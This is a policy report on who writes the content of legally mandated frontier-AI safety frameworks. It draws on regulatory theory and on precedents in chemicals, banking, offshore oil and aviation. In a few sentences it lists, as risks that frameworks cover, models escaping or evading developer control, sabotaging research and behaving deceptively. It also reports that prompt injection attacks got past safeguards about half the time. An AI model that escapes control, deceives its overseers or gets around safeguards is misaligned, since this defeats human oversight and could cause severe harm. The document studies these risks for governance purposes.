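# Who Decides What Goes into Legally Required AI Safety Frameworks

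## What a safety framework contains and which laws require one

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it identifies, assesses and reduces severe risks from its frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Severe risks are those that could kill many people at once or do billions of dollars in damage: help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without human direction, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023. The European Union and three American states have since passed laws on the subject. In practice, whoever fills in the document under those laws decides how careful developers have to be.

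Companies give their safety frameworks different names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. California's law uses the term "frontier AI framework", which AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". New York and Illinois adopted that definition word for word.

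*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the science with an advisory panel from 30 countries, counted at least 12 companies with a safety framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. These frameworks commonly include tests that try to draw out everything a model can do, levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger protection, security against theft of the model, and a list of responses from restricting access to pausing development.

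### An invented framework for one risk

Take an imaginary developer with a new model that knows a great deal of biology. Its framework has four provisions on biological weapons:

1. The model crosses the capability threshold if it raises, by 20 percentage points or more, the share of people with basic biology training who can write a workable plan for producing a dangerous pathogen.
2. To find out, the developer recruits 40 such people before release, gives half of them the model and the other half a search engine, and has specialists mark the plans.
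3. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds a filter that reads each conversation and blocks requests for help with such work.
4. The developer then releases the model only if outside testers get past the filter in no more than one attempt in a thousand. Otherwise the release waits.

The example contains a threshold, a test, a safeguard and a decision rule. A real framework repeats this pattern for other risks at greater length. Writing the four provisions requires five choices, called the content decisions here: which risks the framework covers, which thresholds trigger action, which measures follow, how much remaining risk the developer accepts, and what evidence must show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

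The choice of which risks to cover comes first, because a risk that the document omits never gets a threshold or a test. The imaginary developer wrote about biological weapons, but it could also have covered mass manipulation or the model sabotaging the developer's own research. Real frameworks differ in the risks they cover. Bengio and colleagues found that most of the attention went to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behavior, though some developers covered other risks too.

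The threshold in the example concerns beginners. A developer could instead ask whether the model helps a trained virologist, who starts from a much higher level and might do more harm with a smaller improvement. A developer could also set the threshold at 10 points rather than 20, which would cover more models.

Safety measures protect against different threats. A filter sits between the user and the model, so it doesn't protect against a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs them elsewhere. The developer needs security to prevent that theft. It might also use identity checks to guard against a determined customer, or try to keep the relevant biology out of the training data.

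How much remaining risk to accept is probably the hardest of the five decisions. If each attempt to get past a filter has an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, somebody who makes 1,000 attempts gets through at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A 0.1 percent limit therefore allows far more risk if it applies to each attempt than if it applies to each attacker. Bengio and colleagues reported that, on developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, prompt injection attacks, which feed a model instructions designed to get around its safeguards, succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries. A developer's acceptance criterion is the test it uses to decide that the remaining risk is low enough. The same review found no clear methods for setting one, and in many frameworks a reader can only infer the acceptable level of risk from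 the response that the developer has chosen.

A framework's rule about evidence can matter more than its threshold. Suppose that 9 of the 20 people with the model write a workable plan (45 percent), against 6 of the 20 without it (30 percent). The difference of 15 points is under the 20-point line, but with groups this small its standard error is also about 15 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −15 to +45. The trial cannot distinguish a harmless model from one far over the line. If the framework requires only that the best estimate lie below 20, the model does not need the filter. If it requires confidence that the true figure lies below 20, the model needs the filter. It would still need it if the trial had ten times as many people and the same percentages, because the interval would then run from about 6 to 24.

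One question separate from a framework's content is who may change it. If the trial result had been 25 points, the developer could have changed the threshold to 30 and released the model without the filter. Unless someone outside the developer had to approve that change, the developer would still have complied with its own framework.

The other is who judges the document, and by what test. A compliance review checks whether the developer follows its framework, such as whether it recruited the 40 people and waited for the outside testers. An adequacy review checks whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low, and so whether 40 people and a line at 20 points were good enough. A developer can pass a compliance review under a framework that would fail any adequacy review.

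### From company policy to legal duty

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version of its own in December. Each company promised that if a model reached a given level of capability, it would have certain protections in place before going further, but nobody outside the companies could enforce these promises.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies would set the thresholds themselves, and the commitments carried no penalty. The deadline still seems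 to have had some effect, since over half of the 12 frameworks that Bengio and colleagues counted date from 2025.

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, was the first binding law in the field. Since August 2, 2025, it has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The Act brings in safety frameworks indirectly, through a code of practice that companies may sign to show that they comply.

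California enacted a safety framework requirement on its second attempt. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to submit to yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His veto led to a working group on frontier models and then to a narrower bill, SB 53, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). In the bill's findings, the legislature described published frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already adopted, and said a law was needed because not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

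New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment rewrote the act to follow California's model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that it also changed which developers have the heavier duties, replacing a test based on computing with one based on the developer's revenue. Summaries from 2025 that give a threshold of $100 million spent on computing are therefore out of date.

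Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose core is again close to California's. The main difference is that Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Who must have a framework, and from when

| Law | Who must comply | Document | Who enforces | From when |
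|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Risk assessment and mitigation under the Act; a framework under the voluntary code | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties: August 2, 2025. Enforcement: August 2, 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with revenue above $500 million | Published frontier AI framework | Attorney General | January 1, 2026 |
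| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Published frontier AI framework | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services administers the act | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | Published frontier AI framework and yearly audit report | Attorney General | January 1, 2028 |

The operations in the table are the arithmetic steps used to train a model. Lawmakers use them as a rough measure of capability, and a developer can usually estimate the number before training starts. The American statutes count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The European threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test, so a developer whose model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train can fall under the European rules even though no American state requires a framework for that model. The American laws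 define revenue as the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Under those laws, a developer above the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue must publish a short transparency report with each new model but doesn't need a framework.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, the duty to write and publish a framework begins on January 1, 2028. Law firms' summaries can give the impression that the framework is due sooner, because they stress that audits start in 2028. Starting January 1, 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement about their identity and ownership before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, points out that it expressly rules out private lawsuits, as New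 York's does.

These requirements could change. Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions that determine who SB 53 covers. Congress could make larger changes. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie observed in November 2026 that the federal government had so far relied on voluntary arrangements, and that the bills that would impose duties on developers had yet to become law. One of those bills, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors now wants to preserve state laws that offer more protection than the federal one. Under its own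 terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Compulsory document, open content

The American statutes require a framework but leave nearly every decision about its content to the developer. They partly settle what it must cover by defining a catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage, and to which a model materially contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Otherwise, the developer must describe how it approaches a list of topics, including the thresholds it uses, but the statutes set no threshold for dangerous capability themselves. As SB 53 is written, the imaginary developer could write 60 points instead of 20 and still comply, provided that it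 published the framework and followed it. Failure to follow it carries a civil penalty, so a developer that promises more has more commitments it could be penalized for breaking.

California's lawmakers chose this approach deliberately. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026; lead writer Scott Singer) describes SB 53 as trusting companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management, while equipping public bodies to verify the companies' claims. It lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

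Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that frontier models don't have to meet any substantive standard before release. This is true of the three state laws. New York nearly had such a standard. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the bill its legislature passed in 2025 prohibited deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains no such prohibition.

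California may go further. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations for new legislation that include safety and security standards for developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The legislature, a regulator, the drafters of a code, a standards body or an auditor could write those standards, and so could the developers, who write the thresholds now.

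## Theories of why regulators let firms write their own rules

The idea that companies should write their own safety rules and the state should enforce them is older than AI legislation. Scholars of regulation developed it for mines, drug factories and meat plants, and debated when it should work and how it could fail. California, New York and Illinois have adopted part of that design but left out the step in which a public body approves the company's rules.

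### Enforced self-regulation

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, began his argument in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) with the shortage of government inspectors. Drawing on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies, he concluded that governments would never have the money to inspect businesses properly. Some companies already inspected themselves better. At one Australian drug plant, three inspectors from the American parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week, while the health department sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. Company inspectors usually knew the products better too, and they could run checks that the law did not allow government inspectors to run, such as slipping weak samples into a production run to see whether the laboratory caught them.

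Being able to police yourself is different from wanting to, and Braithwaite saw this as the basic weakness of voluntary schemes. He proposed to keep the company's expertise and add legal force, in a scheme that he called enforced self-regulation:

1. The law obliges each company to write a set of rules for its own circumstances.
2. A government agency takes comments from citizens' groups and others, then approves the rules or sends them back as too lax.
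3. The company sets up an independent compliance group to carry out most of the inspections. Government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough.
4. If managers overrule the compliance group, its director must report them to the agency. A director who keeps quiet commits a crime.
5. The state punishes breaches of the approved rules as breaches of the law.

If the imaginary AI developer with the biology model had to follow this procedure, the agency would read the developer's four provisions before they took effect. It might return them because a 40-person trial is too small to show whether the model crosses the 20-point line. Once the agency had approved a larger trial, the developer's compliance staff would check that the trial took place. If the chief executive released the model without waiting for the results, the compliance director would have to tell the agency,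 which could then prosecute.

In Braithwaite's scheme, the legislature enacts minimum standards that every company's rules must meet, and the agency uses them to judge whether rules are too lax. The legislature could tell a mine safety agency to approve rules so as to halve deaths by a certain year, or it could define a level of environmental threat that is intolerable in all circumstances. Each company then chooses its own measures for keeping risk within the legislature's limits.

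Braithwaite expected tailored rules to be simpler than general ones and quicker to change. When researchers discover a new industrial carcinogen, an agency can spend years drafting a rule that suits every industry. Under his scheme, all companies would have to write stricter rules immediately, and willing companies would follow their new rules while the agency argued with the rest. The agency could also let one company try a new method without worrying that others would cite it as a precedent. He also thought managers would take the rules more seriously if their own company had written them, because they would find it hard to dismiss those rules as stupid. Ayres and Braithwaite included a revised and expanded version of the article in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

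### When to regulate a firm's planning

Braithwaite's article argues for one procedure. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) asked more generally when a government should regulate how a company plans, instead of what it does or what results it gets.

Coglianese and Lazer divided a company's activity into planning, acting and output. A rule about acting requires a particular technology or method, such as a filter that reads every conversation with an AI model. A rule about output sets a result the company must achieve, such as no more than one successful attack in a thousand. A rule about planning requires the company to identify its hazards, choose its own safeguards, keep records and usually carry out the plan. They called this type management-based regulation. It resembles Braithwaite's scheme but covers a wider range of laws, because it includes those that require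 a plan without requiring the government to approve it.

A government can prescribe a technology only if it knows which one works, which is feasible when companies are alike and their methods stay the same. It can prescribe a result only if it can measure that result at reasonable cost. Regulating how companies plan makes most sense where they differ or change quickly and their results are hard to measure.

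Both conditions hold for frontier developers, though neither holds completely. The American framework laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, and no agency can wait for enough catastrophes to judge a developer by its record. Coglianese and Lazer noted the same difficulty with chemical accidents. An agency would have to rely on indirect measures, and the imaginary trial showed how imprecise these can be. Some are better than others. For example, testers can attack a filter thousands of times and count their successes, so a regulator could limit the success rate, although the rate would depend on the testers' skill. Coglianese and Lazer allow for combining such limits with plans that firms write themselves. The US Department of Agriculture, for instance, requires meat plants to write safety plans and also sets limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*.

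The argument that developers differ too much to share a rulebook is weaker. The federal chemical safety rule that Coglianese and Lazer studied covers more than 25,000 facilities, from drug manufacturers to wastewater plants. Only about a dozen AI companies had safety frameworks by late 2025, and they build similar systems by similar methods. They do differ, especially in how they release their models. A developer that publishes its model's weights, for example, can't rely on a filter, because users can run the model without it. Coglianese and Lazer also count an industry as varied if its technology changes over time, as frontier AI's plainly does.

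This distinction affects who should write the rules. If developers differ greatly, each one needs its own text. If the main problem is that the technology changes, an agency, a code's drafters or a standards body could write one text for all developers, provided they could revise it quickly enough. Changing technology is therefore a clearer argument for flexible rules than for rules written by each firm.

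### Why a firm might plan less

Coglianese and Lazer also modeled how a company responds to a planning law. In the first stage, the company decides whether to make a plan, which costs C. If it doesn't, it expects a penalty of P₁. In the second stage, it decides whether to carry out the plan, for a net payoff of M. This payoff can be negative, and the company learns what it is only by planning. If the company makes a plan but doesn't carry it out, it expects a penalty of P₂.

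A company that cares only about money will carry out its safety plan if doing so costs less than the penalty it expects for not doing so. If such a company's tests trigger a safeguard that would delay an AI release at a cost of $50 million, and it expects to pay $1 million on average for skipping the safeguard, it will skip it. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a large fine has little effect if nobody checks whether the company followed its plan.

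Less obviously, enforcing plans can discourage companies from planning. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Its expected gain is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the government will force the company to spend $2 million on it. The company now expects to lose $100,000 by planning, so it would rather not plan.

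A developer covered by a framework law has to write a plan, but it can choose one that commits it to little. Coglianese and Lazer expected that where a regulator cannot evaluate the planning itself, companies will tend to carry out plans that minimize their own costs rather than plans that do the most good for society. Several AI developers wrote frameworks before any law required them to, which suggests that they saw some benefit in having one. But we can't infer from those frameworks what the same companies will promise once breaking a promise carries a penalty.

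### Meta-regulation and co-regulation

Meta-regulation, a term that appears often in discussions of these laws, means that the state supervises a company's system of self-control instead of its individual actions. Christine Parker developed the idea in *The Open Corporation* (2002). In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe the government as a "meta-regulator" that directs organizations to regulate themselves but keeps the power to check whether their internal management is adequate. A meta-regulator for AI would spend less time checking whether a filter worked on a given day than checking whether the developer has people who would notice if it failed, and whether managers listen to them.

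Under co-regulation, public authorities and private parties write the rules together, within a law that sets the aims. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the main example here. According to *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, an article from early 2025, when the code was still in draft, European policymakers at first distrusted such codes as too weak but came to accept them through a series of experiments. These included a 2016 code on illegal hate speech and a 2018 code on disinformation that critics faulted for its lack of enforcement. The AI Act ties its code more closely to the law. If the AI Office finds the code adequate, companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply, while others must do so by different means. If not, the European Commission may write common rules itself.

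| Model | Who drafts | Who approves | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The firm or its trade association | Nobody outside the industry | The firm or its trade association |
| Enforced self-regulation | The firm | A public agency, against minimum standards set by the legislature | The firm's compliance group from day to day; the state punishes breach |
| Management-based regulation | The firm, following criteria in the law | An agency under some laws, nobody under others | The state, sometimes with private auditors |
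| Meta-regulation | The firm | The state judges the firm's system of self-control, not each rule | The firm, under state supervision |
| Co-regulation | Public and private parties together | A public authority, which assesses the shared text | A public authority |

One law can belong to more than one of these categories. The policies Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023 were self-regulation. The three American state laws are a form of management-based regulation in which nobody approves the plan. The European system is co-regulation, but the decision on adequacy applies to the shared code, not to the framework each developer writes under it.

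### Objections and replies

Braithwaite expected companies to try to write rules that suit themselves. Their lawyers would spend more time on the text than any official could, and would slip in provisions whose implications the agency missed. He admitted that he had no satisfactory answer, but noted that companies also evade rules written by the government, and that long, complicated rules give their lawyers the most opportunities to do so. On some matters, he wanted to give companies no discretion. He wrote that the limit on coal dust in mines, for example, should be national and nonnegotiable, and that a mine that could not meet it should go out of business.

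Coglianese and Lazer describe a related problem that regulators can't solve by reading the plan carefully. The state lets a company write the plan because the company knows its own hazards best, but that knowledge also lets the company leave out any hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find by themselves. For example, a developer could leave out a worrying ability it discovers in its model if no outsider has a test for it. The remedies they mention include protecting whistleblowers and measuring some of the data independently, which would give the regulator information from other sources.

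Even good rules may have little effect on what a company does. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec examined American laws that reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance program, in fields such as securities and employment discrimination. She found little evidence that these programs prevent misconduct and growing evidence that they serve largely as window dressing. A company can easily copy the outward signs of a good program, and a court that examines the program after something has gone wrong can't easily tell the difference. Krawiec thought this let some companies off too lightly and pushed honest ones to pay for extra programs that might not work, just to protect themselves in court.

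People who read Braithwaite's drafts raised a version of this objection, doubting above all that a compliance group could stay independent of its employer. He replied that he had seen tough compliance groups win arguments with managers at drug companies, and that their place in the company made a difference. At some American firms, only the president could overrule the quality control director's decision on a batch of drugs, and had to do so in writing. Few presidents would sign for such a risk for the sake of one batch. That reasoning may not apply to an AI developer, where the decision could concern the company's most important product of the year and the president may want the release more than anyone. The criminal penalty for a compliance director who hides an overruling seems a better safeguard, because it gives the director a personal reason to report it.

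Krawiec's evidence concerns programs that earn companies lighter treatment, not a duty to publish a framework and follow it, and she did not claim that cooperative regulation always fails. Her point about imitation still applies. A court can readily find out whether a developer recruited 40 people for a trial, but it would struggle to tell whether the developer had kept a promise to conduct "appropriate" testing. More sympathetic scholars have been cautious too. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that these strategies deserve more attention but are unlikely to produce results significant or reliable enough to make them society's main approach to protecting the environment.

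Sociologists have described how company practice can change the meaning of the law. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule*, call this process legal endogeneity. Judges take part of their idea of compliance from what organizations already do, so organizations help shape the law that is supposed to shape them from outside. In the article's example, employment discrimination, employers adopted grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, which came to symbolize compliance, first inside the organizations and later in court. An earlier article, *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, describes the steps. Professionals such as lawyers and personnel managers promote a way to comply, companies adopt it to cut costs and signal good faith, and courts then build it into their understanding of fairness. As a result, a judge can end up considering whether an employer had a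 grievance procedure instead of whether it discriminated.

Companies invented safety frameworks and California's legislature then made them compulsory, so part of this process happened before any court was involved. Writing a good industry practice into law is reasonable, and the legislature had few other models. The risk is that a court or an attorney general deciding whether a developer took reasonable care will later treat having a framework as proof that it did. Braithwaite's legislated minimum offers some protection, since it gives officials a standard that did not come from the companies. But agencies can also absorb an industry's assumptions, and their approval could then make a weak framework look better than it is.

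An agency that approves tailored rules also needs enough staff to read a different set for every company. Braithwaite thought the burden was manageable, because companies would copy large parts of each other's rules. Federal officials told him that they could approve most coal mine plans with a couple of days' work, though an unusual one might take up to 30 days. Coglianese and Lazer were less optimistic after looking at meat inspection, where officials in two large offices said they would need up to five more years to review the plans they already had. Inspectors in the plants could tell whether a company was following its plan (a compliance review, in the terms used for AI frameworks) but could not judge the plan's design (an adequacy review).

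Frontier AI has few frameworks to review. At 30 working days each, one official could review a dozen in less than two years. If each took ten times as long, the job would take about 16 people a year. It would be harder to find people who can judge a biological threshold or a test for deceptive behavior, since many of them already work for the developers. Developers also revise their frameworks, and if every revision needed approval, a slow agency could leave a company stuck with outdated safeguards. Braithwaite's scheme would then lose its speed, one of its main attractions. An agency could avoid some of this by letting developers tighten their rules immediately and reviewing only changes that loosen them.

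### The missing approval step

Under the Clean Water Act, American oil companies had to write plans for preventing spills, and a company that departed from its plan faced a civil penalty of $5,000 a day, even though no agency had approved the plan. The Environmental Protection Agency normally reviewed a plan only after a spill. Braithwaite remarked that in this respect the agency had gone beyond his own proposal. California's SB 53 works in much the same way, but with fewer checks on what companies write. The oil companies had to follow the agency's guidelines, and a professional engineer had to certify that each plan met good engineering practice.

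Coglianese and Lazer write that a regulator can approve a company's plan in advance, keep it on file without approving it, or check it later, at an inspection or after an accident. They argue that early involvement is more useful when nobody can say clearly beforehand what makes a plan acceptable, and when companies might treat planning as a paper exercise. Both concerns apply to AI frameworks. The main argument against advance approval is cost. Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance while the United States did not, apparently because the American agency had less money per plant. This argument is weaker for AI because there are so few frontier developers.

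Braithwaite thought it was acceptable to give private rules the force of law only if the government approved them. He conceded that punishing people for breaking rules written by a company might sound radical, but answered that an agency would first have checked those rules against standards set by the legislature. He also considered the charge that his scheme would turn large corporations into governments without voters, and replied that an elected government could veto what they wrote. Both replies depend on the government reviewing the rules.

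If an agency had to approve each framework but the legislature set no minimum standard, the agency would have to decide for itself how much risk the public should accept. It could allow too much risk, or accept whatever level the developers had chosen. But a public body would have made the decision and would have to defend it. Without approval, the law holds each developer to whatever it chose to promise.

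## How firm-written safety plans worked in other industries

By the end of the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to write plans for reducing toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the Massachusetts law, the Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, to public alarm over a cluster of childhood leukemia cases in the town of Woburn. Industry negotiated the law with an activist group that looked likely to win outright bans on many chemicals. The resulting compromise requires a company to study how toxic chemicals move through its plant, write a plan to use less of them, and have a state-authorized planner certify that the plan meets the law's criteria. The law sets no target and does not require the company to carry out the plan.

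### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

These laws seem to have reduced pollution anyway. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those in the 14 states with planning laws to those elsewhere. Plants under planning laws cut their toxic releases by more pounds and were more likely to reduce waste at its source instead of treating it afterwards.

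A likely reason is that planning sometimes saved the company money. A factory that wastes less solvent buys less of it, but a manager who has never measured the waste may not know how much there is to save. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, planning revealed measures with a positive payoff, so the company carried them out without any threat.

Bennear's result is limited because plants report their own releases, and counting pounds treats a mild chemical like a dangerous one. States were also running other programs at the time, which offered technical advice, seminars, grants and awards, or charged fees and penalties connected with reporting. In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and found that such programs cut a factory's yearly releases by 11 to 15 percent on average. If the states with planning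 laws also ran these programs, some of the improvement may have come from them. Federal clean air rules, which cover about half of all reported releases by weight, make the effect of the planning laws even harder to isolate.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's own program had less evidence of success. The industry's American trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but each company decided by how much. Each company also assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox examined the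 program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox collected emissions data for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because this method relied only on companies that joined or left during the period. The evidence that members did no better is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did worse.

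The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over those years, which a defender of the program could point to. King and Lenox themselves suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, by drawing attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier and leave them less room to improve. But poor performers had a clear motive to join, because after an accident they could cite their membership as proof that they had followed accepted practice.

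Nuclear power companies had a self-regulation program with stronger enforcement. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute involved fewer companies than Responsible Care, and government regulation had reduced competition among them. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered the plant to shut down.

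By 2002, the chemical industry was answering critics of Responsible Care by pointing to its new management system and a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programs rely on impartial checks on who complies and on either pressure from activists or the threat of government regulation.

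Inspection appears to matter even when companies volunteer to police themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined which American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept such a commitment, using data from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record or had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Regulators do not choose whom to watch at random, so the study cannot establish how much of the difference inspection caused. Still, it suggests that a written promise is unlikely to reform a careless company. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

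### Banks that estimated their own risk

If a regulator approved each company's method in advance, would that solve the problem? Banking offers unusually good evidence that it might not.

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers fail to repay. Until 2007, regulators sorted loans into broad categories and set a flat capital requirement for each. The Basel II agreement then allowed banks to use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A higher estimate meant the bank needed more capital for that loan. Supervisors had to approve every model first, and a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year and correct it if defaults did not match the estimates.

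*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies how this worked in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 large ones chose the new approach, and those 45 made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time over several years. So for a while, two of these banks could lend to the same company and both estimate its probability of default, but only one stood to gain from a low estimate.

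The bank that stood to gain reported a default probability 22 to 29 percent lower than the other bank did. If the other bank put a company's chance of default at 0.38 percent, the bank that stood to gain would typically put it between 0.27 and 0.30 percent. Borrowers also defaulted more often than the approved models predicted. Behn and colleagues roughly estimated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

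The banks seem to have known that loans under the approved models were riskier than they reported. They charged higher interest on these loans than on their other loans, even though they reported lower risk for them. They understated risk most when they gained most from doing so, for instance when they were short of capital. They also understated it more under the version of the rules that let them estimate more of the inputs.

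None of this required fraud, and banks did not suddenly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. The models did worst on loans made after the reform, a pattern Behn and colleagues liken to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Many of these banks ran more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so even a supervisor who had approved them all could not easily see where the estimates were biased.

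The figures come from corporate loans in one country up to 2012, a period that included a severe recession, so some of the unexpected defaults may have been bad luck. But bad luck cannot explain why two banks disagreed about the same company in the direction that suited one of them. Behn and colleagues did not weigh the shortfall in capital against the benefits of the extra lending it allowed.

The imaginary AI developer would be in much the same position as these banks, even if an agency approved its 20-point threshold and a larger trial. The developer would still recruit the participants, write the questions and pay the specialists who mark the answers. Each of those choices could push the result down a little, even if nobody decided to cheat.

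### Safety cases on oil platforms

The British offshore regulator judges a broader document. On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The most likely cause was that the night crew started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the official inquiry, criticized both the operator's management and the government's inspections in *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990). He considered the inspections too superficial to test whether that management worked.

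Cullen recommended that every operator write a safety case identifying what could cause a major accident on its platform, assessing the risks, and showing that its equipment and management controlled them. British chemical plants already had to submit something similar, but they did not need the authorities to accept it. Cullen wanted offshore operators to need the regulator's acceptance, and he wanted that regulator to be the Health and Safety Executive instead of the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production. The government agreed. Under regulations from 1992, no platform could operate without an accepted safety case, and operators had to show that they had reduced the risk of a major accident as far as was reasonably practicable.

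This is close to what Braithwaite had proposed, and many people in the field regard it as the model for firm-written safety plans. But the evidence that it worked is weaker than its reputation suggests. Every platform in British waters came under the rules within a few years, which leaves no comparison group. The government also introduced specific requirements after the disaster, including emergency valves on pipelines, so nobody can say how much of any later improvement came from the safety cases. The main lesson is that an operator has to persuade the regulator that its platform is safe enough, whereas a company under a planning law only has to show that it has a plan.

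### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation has strict federal safety standards, and an aircraft can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. But the FAA delegates much of the checking to manufacturers. Some Boeing engineers confirm on the agency's behalf that their employer's designs meet the rules.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the malfunction within seconds. It therefore rated the hazard well below catastrophic, which allowed the design to depend on one sensor. As with the German banks, Boeing supplied the estimate that determined how strict a rule it had to meet.

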